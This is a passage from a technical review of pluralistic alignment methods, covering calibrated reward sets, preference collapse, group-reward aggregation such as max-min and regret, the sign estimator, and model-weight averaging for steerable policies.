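Adding a variance without anchors brought no benefit. With anchors, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points over the single score. In a test with a smaller model, half of the anchor labels preserved most of the gain. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy or to pick the best of several responses, the anchored versions again did best, according to a separate reward model. Choosing by a low quantile worked better than choosing by the mean.

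It's less clear that the method measures human disagreement. The theory assumes that the anchor labels and the comparisons reflect the same people's opinions. In these experiments, an AI model scored each response once, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores, so the labels contain no information about how much people's opinions vary. The labels also add a strong model's knowledge to the training data, which could raise accuracy even if the learned spread were meaningless. A developer who wants to measure disagreement would need the annotators themselves to rate single responses.

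### Reward functions that disagree in the right proportions

A distribution for each response doesn't show how opinions fit together. If A and B both divide people, the model treats their scores as independent draws, although the people who like A may be the ones who dislike B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a set of complete reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weight of the functions that favour a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the weight should score A higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares:

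$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big], \qquad \hat p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose three reward functions rank three responses as follows.

| Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A, B, C |
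| 0.3 | C, A, B |
| 0.3 | B, C, A |

The functions that rank A above B have a total weight of 0.7. Those that rank B above C also total 0.7, and those that rank C above A total 0.6. If the same shares of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the set is perfectly calibrated. No single reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

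A perfect match could require as many reward functions as there are annotators, but an approximate one needs far fewer. Halpern and colleagues prove that some set of $k = \lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ equally weighted functions has a calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$, however large the population. In the proof, they pick $k$ annotators at random and give each one a reward function that reproduces their preferences. If a share $p$ of the population prefers a response, the share of the sample that prefers it has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average error over all possible samples is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one sample has an error no larger than this.

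Seven functions are enough for an error of 0.04, which means a typical miss of 20 percentage points, and 25 are enough for a typical miss of 10. The theorem assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, without ties, and that the reward model is flexible enough to reproduce each person's preferences. It doesn't provide a way to find the set. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

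A calibrated set may include a reward function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers while limiting how much calibration worsens, but the guarantee is loose. In one case, it allows the typical calibration error to grow from 5 percentage points to 30. If the best possible function disagreed with annotators 10% of the time, the guarantee would rule out only functions that disagreed with them more than 80% of the time.

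### Training the set one function at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, not on majority labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's current prediction from the annotators' share.
3. Train another reward model to predict what is left over.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimise the calibration error.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

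If the first model scores A above B and 70% of annotators agree, the remainder is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. This negative remainder pushes the next model towards B.

The researchers trained eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets. Three of the datasets had human judgments, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair. The fourth used ten existing reward models as annotators. On all four datasets, sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, even one that always matched the majority. The gains levelled off at about six functions.

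Beating the single function is easy on some of the datasets, because it can only predict 0% or 100%. If a majority has share $p$, siding with it gives a squared error of $(1-p)^2$, while predicting an even split gives $(p-0.5)^2$, which is smaller by $0.75-p$. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, the average majority was 63%, so predicting 50% for every pair would beat the best single function by 0.12. The single function is harder to beat on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%. Comparing the set with the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would be a more demanding test.

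The functions ranked new responses differently, but the differences weren't always about values. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the responses that five of the functions ranked highest were all cautious and neutral, and differed mostly in length, tone and emphasis. All the candidate responses came from one model, so there may have been no sharply opposed ones to choose from.

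### From a 60/40 split to near-certainty

Even when a reward model accurately captures disagreement among annotators, the trained policy can fail to reflect it, because the usual KL penalty is too weak to preserve the proportions. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward model scores A only 0.41 higher, but with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving A 98.3% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores the minority preference.

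Raising $\beta$ to 1 restores the 60/40 split only if the reference policy finds both responses equally likely. If the reference policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, the trained policy gives A just 14% of the time. Such imbalances are common. When the researchers sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference policy often gave one of them nearly all of the probability, perhaps because longer texts are less probable.

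**Preference matching.** Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with the logarithm of the policy's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The reference policy no longer affects the result, and a score gap of 0.41 leads to exactly a 60/40 split. But the new term rewards variety of every kind, including nonsense. Training OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with this term produced unreadable text. The researchers therefore apply it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

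They measured the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At $\beta = 1$, the modified method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B. At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the reduction was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens at $\beta = 1$, and entropy, a standard measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

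Even perfect matching would apply to individual texts, not to the views they express. Suppose there are 10 ways to word view A and 40 ways to word view B, and every wording of A beats every wording of B 60% of the time. The policy then expresses view A in only 27% of its replies.

**Soft preference objectives.** A developer can train on vote shares instead of majority labels. For DPO, the loss for a pair with share $p$ becomes

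$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\rho(y_1) - \log\rho(y_2)$$

where $\rho$ is the same ratio as in ordinary DPO. With a majority label, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With $p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.6$.

Training on vote shares makes predictions better calibrated. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, single-score models trained on vote shares had lower Brier scores on PPE-P than those trained on majority labels, 0.236 against 0.295 with MultiPref and 0.267 against 0.285 with HelpSteer3. Policies trained with the majority-label model also deteriorated quickly, because they learned to exploit its errors. But training on vote shares doesn't prevent collapse, because DPO still sharpens the split at the usual $\beta$. A developer who wants to keep the split also has to change the penalty,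 for example by weighting variety separately, as Slocum and colleagues propose.

**Drawing a policy at random.** With a calibrated set of reward functions, a developer can train one policy for each function and draw one policy for each request, with probabilities equal to the functions' weights. Even if each policy collapses onto the response its reward function scores highest, the mixture still includes all of those responses. In the example with three functions, users would see A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. If only A and B were available, they would see A 70% of the time.

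This approach requires training and storing several policies. Halpern and colleagues tested it only indirectly, by having each reward function choose among 100 responses from one model, so they didn't measure whether a mixture of trained policies stays calibrated. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer than a view drawn at random.

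### Views without known holders

None of these methods can identify who holds which view. Suppose annotators split evenly between blunt and gentle replies to one prompt, and between religious and secular replies to another. One calibrated set might pair blunt with secular and gentle with religious, while another does the reverse. Both match every vote share, so anonymous data can't determine which combination real people hold. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated set, not the true one. They also suggest choosing a policy from the set to suit a user's stated preferences, but a user who asks for religious replies might also get a tone they don't want.

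Matching every pair doesn't guarantee a match on larger choices either. If half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But when choosing from all three, nobody in the first population would pick B, while half of the second would.

The methods also can't distinguish a lasting split from noise. If everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time, a calibrated set still gives 30% of its weight to functions that favour B, so a policy drawn from the set will sometimes produce answers that support a view nobody holds. Distributional preference learning has the same weakness, because careless choices and opposed values can both widen the spread. Khorasani and colleagues warn that even their fitted noise scale may reflect uncertain annotators, difficult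 tasks, unclear prompts or errors in their own models. Before preserving a split, a developer should check it by repeating questions and letting annotators choose a tie.

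## Training one compromise policy for all groups

Many developers release the same model to everyone. Even if they have learned a separate reward for each group, from labels or by discovering hidden groups, they still have to combine those rewards into one training objective. How they combine them determines which groups' preferences the model favors when the groups disagree.

### Three ways to combine group rewards

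Let $w_u$ be group $u$'s share of the population and $J_u(\pi)$ the average reward that the group gets from policy $\pi$. There are three main objectives, each with the usual penalty for drifting:

- **Average reward** maximises $\sum_u w_u J_u(\pi)$.
- **The max-min objective** maximises $\min_u J_u(\pi)$, the reward of the worst-off group.
- **Min-max regret** minimises $\max_u \big[J_u(\pi_u^*) - J_u(\pi)\big]$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone. The difference in brackets is the group's regret, or how far it falls below its own best option.

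These objectives can lead to three different answers, as in this example with two groups and three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (80%) | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Group 2 (20%) | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average reward | 8.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Largest regret | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Response A is best by average score, B by max-min, and C by regret. C leaves group 1 three points below its best score and group 2 two points below its own. A policy can also mix responses. The best mixture under max-min uses B 80% of the time and C 20%, which gives both groups an average score of 4.6.

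Only the average depends on group sizes. Under the other two objectives, group 2 would have the same influence even if it made up 1% of the population, so the resulting policy depends heavily on who decides what counts as a group.

Adding 10 to all of group 2's scores makes them 10, 15 and 13, a change that comparisons can't reveal. The average goes up by 2 for every response, so A still has the highest average. The regrets stay the same, so regret still picks C. But max-min switches from B to A, group 2's least favourite response, because group 1 now has the lower score for every response.

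### Why only weighted sums are well defined

Shirali and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose a function $f$ combines the groups' scores for a response, $r = (r_1, r_2, \dots)$, into a single score. Adding a constant to each group's scores, $c = (c_1, c_2, \dots)$, changes nobody's choices, so it shouldn't change the best policy either. The best policy depends on gaps in the combined score, so for any two responses with scores $r$ and $r'$,

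$$f(r'+c) - f(r+c) = f(r') - f(r) \quad \text{for every } c$$

Setting $c = -r$ gives $f(r'-r) - f(0) = f(r') - f(r)$. With $\psi(s) = f(s) - f(0)$, this means $\psi(r+s) = \psi(r) + \psi(s)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so $f$ must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant).

The theorem rules out max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards. It doesn't cover regret, because $f$ uses only the response's own scores, while regret also uses the score each group gives its favourite response.

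The theorem allows any set of weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight everyone equally and think other weights need a strong justification. They accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, but comparisons can't show who those people are.

The average and regret also have a weakness, because they depend on the scale of each group's scores. If group 2's scores were five times as large, the average would pick C and regret would pick B. But larger gaps between a group's scores may only mean that the group chooses more consistently.

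### Can max-min be rescued?

Defenders of max-min can reply that the theorem is about missing information and doesn't show that protecting the worst-off group is a bad aim. If a developer could find a common zero point for the groups' scores, max-min would be well defined.

One way is to assume that some option is worth the same to everyone. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) includes such an "outside option", worth zero to every user. For a chatbot, it might be a refusal to answer. However, the choice of this option can decide the result. In the example, max-min picks whichever of A, B or C is assumed to be worth zero to both groups, because any move away from that response makes one group worse off.

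Another way is to ask people to rate single responses, but people use rating scales differently. A developer could also replace each group's reward with a win rate against a reference model, since win rates are between 0 and 1 for every group. The result would then again depend on the choice of reference model.

Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic about egalitarian objectives. They compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but the first has higher Nash welfare. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such cases apart if rewards are linear in known features. A developer could then optimise any welfare function.

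But the linear model sets the zero point by assumption, because it gives a response whose features are all zero a reward of zero for everyone. Shifting the features by a fixed amount wouldn't change any choice, but it could change which group is worst off. So max-min always requires a judgement about what is equally good for different groups, and that judgement can't come from the comparison data.

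### Training on the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues train a max-min policy as follows:

1. Learn a reward model for each group.
2. Sample responses from the current policy and calculate each group's average reward.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Nothing in this loop gives the reward models a common zero point, so an arbitrary constant could determine which group step 3 selects.

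They tested the method on their three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows win rates against the original model, with GPT-4 as judge. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Groups divided over | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Length | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
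| Friendliness | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over the models trained on 10:1 data, without lowering the majority's. But max-min's reward models were trained on evenly balanced data, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The gains over that column range from 0.8 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, even the largest could be due to chance.

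The smaller experiment with film reviews did use unequal groups, and its max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Max-min gives a small group a lot of influence over the policy, but the group's reward model is trained on very few comparisons. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons would have about 4.5 times the error of one trained on all of them. Max-min then trains the policy on that unreliable reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that max-min needed a minority of about 20% before the two groups' results were nearly equal.

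The paper's shared features describe a few common traits, and only the weights on those traits are learned separately for each group. A group's weights must add up to one, so with two traits, each group needs only one separately learned number. Sharing the features does not change the max-min objective.

The table compares the two methods by the minority's win rate against a max-min policy trained on the true rewards. All the groups were simulated. In the film-review test, everyone valued short reviews, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the maths test, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones.

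| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference in the maths test with a 5% minority. With minorities of 15% and 20%, plain max-min did better, perhaps because separate reward models had enough data and the shared layer had become a constraint. The results are also erratic. Max-min did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and the shared version's win rate in maths fell as the minority supplied more data. Sharing traits probably helps very small groups, but the size of the benefit is unclear from these figures.

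The supporting theory is weaker than it looks. One result is that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But a group's weights affect only its own comparisons, so if a group has made a single comparison, a million comparisons from other people won't help estimate its weights. Another result is that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is most varied. This can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

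### Protecting groups without a reward model

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the worst-case idea directly to DPO. (It shares its initials with Group Relative Policy Optimization but is unrelated.) It looks for the policy whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g)$$

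Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. Training alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}$, where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The second updates the policy to reduce the weighted sum of losses. Groups that the policy fits badly gain weight until it fits them better.

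The DPO loss depends only on score gaps, so this method avoids the problem of the missing zero point. But a high loss doesn't always mean a policy serves a group badly. If a group's members split 60/40 on every pair, the group's loss can't fall below 0.67 under any policy. For a group that splits 90/10, the minimum is 0.33. Training may concentrate on the first group because its members disagree, even when no policy could fit it better.

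Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead. Their method starts from the policies $\pi_k^*$ that EM-DPO has trained for each hidden group, and measures the regret of a compromise policy $\pi$ as

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k^*}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

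As in DPO, the method computes the reward from the policy's probabilities, and the unknown constant for each prompt cancels. It gives each group a weight $w_k$ and each annotator's comparisons a weight of $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$. After a few batches of weighted DPO, it recalculates each group's regret $R_k$ and sets $w_k$ proportional to $e^{\eta R_k}$.

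| Largest regret of any hidden group | Opinion surveys | Personality types |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the group policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the method cut the largest regret by 46% on the surveys and 17% on the personality data. Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that the regrets on the personality data were almost halved is true only in comparison with the equal mixture. Regret also depends on the clustering, because it compares the compromise with the policies that EM-DPO found. If those policies don't match real groups, low regret doesn't show that real groups are well served.

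### Training directly on average reward

A developer who settles on average reward still can't get it from anonymous comparisons. Ordinary DPO treats the pooled choice probability as if it came from the average score gap, but the average of a curve isn't the curve at the average. Shirali and colleagues correct for this with the next term of a Taylor expansion. If $\Delta$ is one person's score gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, then

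$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

The correction requires the variance of the gap across people, and two labels from the same person can supply it. Let $J_1$ be the chance that one person, judging a pair twice, would pick the first response both times, and $p$ the chance of picking it once. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) \approx \frac{J_1 - p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

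The numerator is a quarter of what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. A model can learn from pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then predict the result if the two comparisons were identical, so annotators don't have to make the same comparison twice.

For example, suppose half of annotators prefer one response by 2 points and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1 point. The response wins 69% of comparisons, from which ordinary DPO estimates a gap of 0.80. An annotator who compared the pair twice would pick that response both times with probability 51.3%, compared with 47.7% if all annotators had the same preferences. Using this repeat rate, the corrected loss estimates a gap of 1.01.

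The approximation is worse when some gaps are large. For the three groups who wanted summaries of different lengths, the corrected loss would still rank medium above long, even though long has the higher average reward. In a simulation with three types of user, Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than the theory suggests brought the policy closer to the best one.

#### A loss that uses only unanimous judgements

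With more data, a developer can remove the error completely. Suppose one member of every group judges each pair, and the groups are equally large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a group picks the first response are $e^{\Delta_u}$, so the odds that all the groups pick it, as opposed to all rejecting it, are the product of these:

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } y_1)}{P(\text{all pick } y_2)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

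Choices on unanimous pairs therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward gap is the groups' average gap times the number of groups. Training with DPO on only those pairs, with the gap scaled by the same factor, gives the policy that is best for average reward.

In the summaries example, the groups' gaps between long and medium are 3, −1 and −1. All three groups pick long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. Long therefore correctly wins, with 73% of the unanimous judgements, even though medium narrowly wins the pooled vote. But this method uses only 9% of the data, and it works only because people sometimes choose against their own preferences. If everyone always picked their favourite, these groups would never agree. The loss also relies on the Bradley-Terry model accurately predicting how often such rare choices happen.

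Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. They prove that, with more than three groups, any such loss that is guaranteed to find the best policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. It therefore cannot recover any information from the other 91%.

In the researchers' test with simulated preferences about length, the unanimous loss raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. The test avoided the shortage of data because they redrew the three groups' choices for each pair until all three matched, which isn't possible with real annotators. A more practical option is to train a reward model for each group, average the scores, use the averages to relabel the comparisons and then run ordinary DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer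 has to train and store several models.

### The sign estimator and other uses of majority votes

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can also make an assumption about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that differences are symmetric, meaning that for any pair of responses, the gap between a person's two rewards is as likely to be a given amount above the average gap as below it. The response with the higher average reward then wins a majority of comparisons, because the vote splits evenly when the average gap is zero and a response's share rises as the gap grows in its favor.

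The sign estimator therefore ignores the size of each majority when it predicts choices and looks for scores that put the winner first as often as possible:

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\big]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the annotator chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. With a separate score for each response, this is the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. The sign function has no useful slope for training, so in practice a steep logistic curve replaces it. The method recovers the order of the responses but not the scale of the rewards, and halving its error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

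Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator with GPT-4o-mini playing 200 personas based on real people's survey answers. The learned reward ranked about 8% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 12% for standard training. It also did better than mixtures of two, three or five reward models, even though the mixtures used annotator identifiers. However, each simulated annotator had judged only five pairs, which is very little data for fitting a mixture. On real human feedback, the 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions than the standard method.

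The sign estimator corrects a bias against people with firm preferences when such people are equally common on both sides. This symmetry is least plausible where protection matters most, when a small group has strong objections. The estimator doesn't help such a group. Aouad and colleagues motivate the method with a case in which standard training picks a response that 70% of people slightly prefer and 30% strongly reject. The sign estimator picks the same response, because with two responses both methods follow the majority.

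Nash learning from human feedback also uses pairwise votes, but it doesn't score responses. It looks for the policy whose responses do best in comparisons with those of the strongest possible opposing policy. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and no other policy can beat it on average. Halpern and colleagues report that this method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average reward when each annotator makes one comparison. With only two possible responses, though, it always gives the one the majority prefers.

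### Annotators who exaggerate

All these objectives assume that people report their preferences honestly, but a shared policy gives them a reason not to. Suppose ten annotators each state how often the model should take a certain position, and the developer uses the average. Nine say 50% and the tenth wants 60%. If the tenth answers honestly, the average is 51%, but if they claim to want 100%, it is 55%, which is closer to what they want.

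*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea from auction theory to discourage annotators from misreporting their preferences. Annotators spread probability over the possible answers instead of choosing one, and pay a cost that depends on what they report. The paper assumes each annotator cares about this cost and about how close the combined opinion is to their own. It sets the costs so that honesty is the best strategy, just as some auctions make it best to bid what an item is worth to you.

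This would be awkward to run with crowd workers, who expect to receive money for their answers, and it depends on knowing how people weigh money against influence. Workers who will never use the model also have little reason to manipulate it. Manipulation is a greater risk when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who may be organised and care about the result.

Max-min is especially easy to manipulate if a developer uses ratings to fix the zero point. Suppose group 2's true scores for responses A, B and C are 10, 15 and 13, and max-min picks A, the group's least favourite. If everyone in the group rates every response 10 points lower, the group appears to be the worst off and max-min switches to B, the group's favourite.

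## Training one policy that can be steered between preferences

A steerable policy takes a preference setting along with the prompt and adjusts its answers to match, whereas a compromise policy gives the same answer to people who want different things. The adapters for 13 US groups already allow a choice of profile, but each came from its own training run, and there was no setting between two profiles. The methods below also allow such blends.

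In most of this research, the setting is a list of weights $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, one for each reward. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Researchers try many settings and plot the resulting average scores against each other. The scores from the best settings form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, on which no score can rise without another falling.

### A blend with weights 0.7 and 0.3

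Suppose one reward measures detail and the other brevity, and three replies to a question score as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 × detail + 0.3 × brevity | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

B scores highest on the blend, although it isn't the best reply on either quality alone. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives all three replies equal probability, the best policy for the blended reward produces B 88% of the time and A 12%.

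Now take two specialist policies, $\pi_1$ trained only on detail and $\pi_2$ only on brevity. The first writes A more than 99.99% of the time and the second writes C just as often. Choosing between them at random, 70% to 30%, would almost never produce B. But multiplying their probabilities does, because each specialist is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$ and so

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)^{0.7}\;\pi_2(y\mid x)^{0.3}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(0.7\,r_1+0.3\,r_2)/\beta}$$

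The right-hand side is the best policy for the blended reward. In principle, a developer who has the two specialists can therefore produce the best policy for any blend of their rewards without further training.

### Averaging the weights of separately tuned models

Running two models and multiplying their probabilities doubles the cost of every reply. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the models' internal weights instead. They start from one fine-tuned model, train a copy on each reward with reinforcement learning, and store the copies. At the time of use, they compute

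$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the full list of weights of copy $i$. For the blend above, every number in the new model is 0.7 times the number in the detail model plus 0.3 times the number in the brevity model. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of its ingredients.

The alternative is to train directly on a blended reward such as $0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2$, which takes a new training run for every blend. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-7B, with one reward for the completeness of a summary and one for its factual accuracy. Averaging needed only two training runs and produced about as good a trade-off curve. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and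 direct training 1.186.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to preferences that users state. They trained six policies, two for each of three choices: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one option from each pair, and the system averages the three matching policies. Ten such choices would give 1,024 combinations but require only 20 policies, and each new option would require only one more.

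They were compared mainly with a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, including two baselines not shown in the table.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
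| One policy trained with preferences in the prompt | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Averaged policies | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and the 24 human judges disagreed about the winner. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4 favoured the averaged policies 53% of the time and the humans only 44%. The test used just 50 prompts. Jang and colleagues had also used those prompts to choose which version of each policy to keep, which biases the results in favour of every method that involved reinforcement learning. When GPT-4 judged which reply was better in general, ordinary RLHF came first, ahead of the averaged policies.

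### When averaged weights and blended rewards give different models

Averaging the weights would exactly reproduce the formula for the blended policy if each response's score inside the network (the number that becomes its probability) changed in proportion to changes in the weights. Networks are nearly linear in this way only when the changes are small, so the copies need to start from the same model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues found that doubling the length of training did no harm, but they know of no full theoretical guarantee, and their proof covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

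Low-rank adapters, each a product of two thin matrices $BA$, show how the approximation can fail. If a developer averages the thin matrices of two adapters separately, the combined change is

$$(0.7B_1+0.3B_2)(0.7A_1+0.3A_2) = 0.49\,B_1A_1+0.09\,B_2A_2+0.21\,(B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

The first adapter's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.49 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.09, and the last term combines matrices from different adapters that were never trained together. Averaging each adapter's matrix product instead avoids this error, though the rest of the network is still nonlinear.

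Specialists may also not have learned enough for their blend to work. The blend produces B only if the detail specialist rates B far above C, but that specialist writes either of them less than once in 10,000 replies, so reinforcement learning barely trains it to tell them apart. A policy trained directly on the blend writes B often and learns from the results.

Both problems should get worse as the rewards conflict more, and Rame and colleagues saw this happen. With two similar measures of how attractive an image is, averaging beat direct training. In image captioning, direct training won when one of the rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. They accept that averaging will probably do worse when rewards are completely opposed. Most of their language tests used reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate, so those tests provide little evidence about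 opposed preferences. The personalized soups also never blended "simple" with "expert", because each user picked one or the other.

In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise rewarded soups for ignoring how competing objectives affect one another. Their method trains each policy on a mixture of rewards before merging the policies. For example, a developer might train one policy on an 80/20 blend of two rewards and another on a 20/80 blend. Merging them in a ratio of 5 to 1 then gives a 70/30 blend, and both policies have already been trained to balance the two rewards.

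### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains only one model and uses no reinforcement learning. It scores every response in a dataset with each reward model and adds the scores to that response's prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on the prompts and responses teaches the model what a reply with, say, a detail score of 1.2 and a brevity score of −0.4 looks like. Bad responses are useful too, because they are paired with low scores.

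Few responses in an ordinary dataset score well on every reward, so a second stage generates more. The model receives prompts that specify the maximum value for every reward except one, and a random value for that one. The reward models score its responses, and training continues on those that pass a high threshold on at least one reward, together with some of the original data selected in the same way.

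During use, the system must turn preference weights into requested scores. Suppose there are two rewards, each scored from −2 to 3. The simplest rule places each request along that range in proportion to its weight, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become requests for 1.5 and −0.5. These requests describe a mediocre reply when a better one may be available. For two rewards, Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for any reward with a weight of at least 0.5, and double the other weight before applying the simple rule. This changes the requests to 3 and 1, and the method worked better in their tests.

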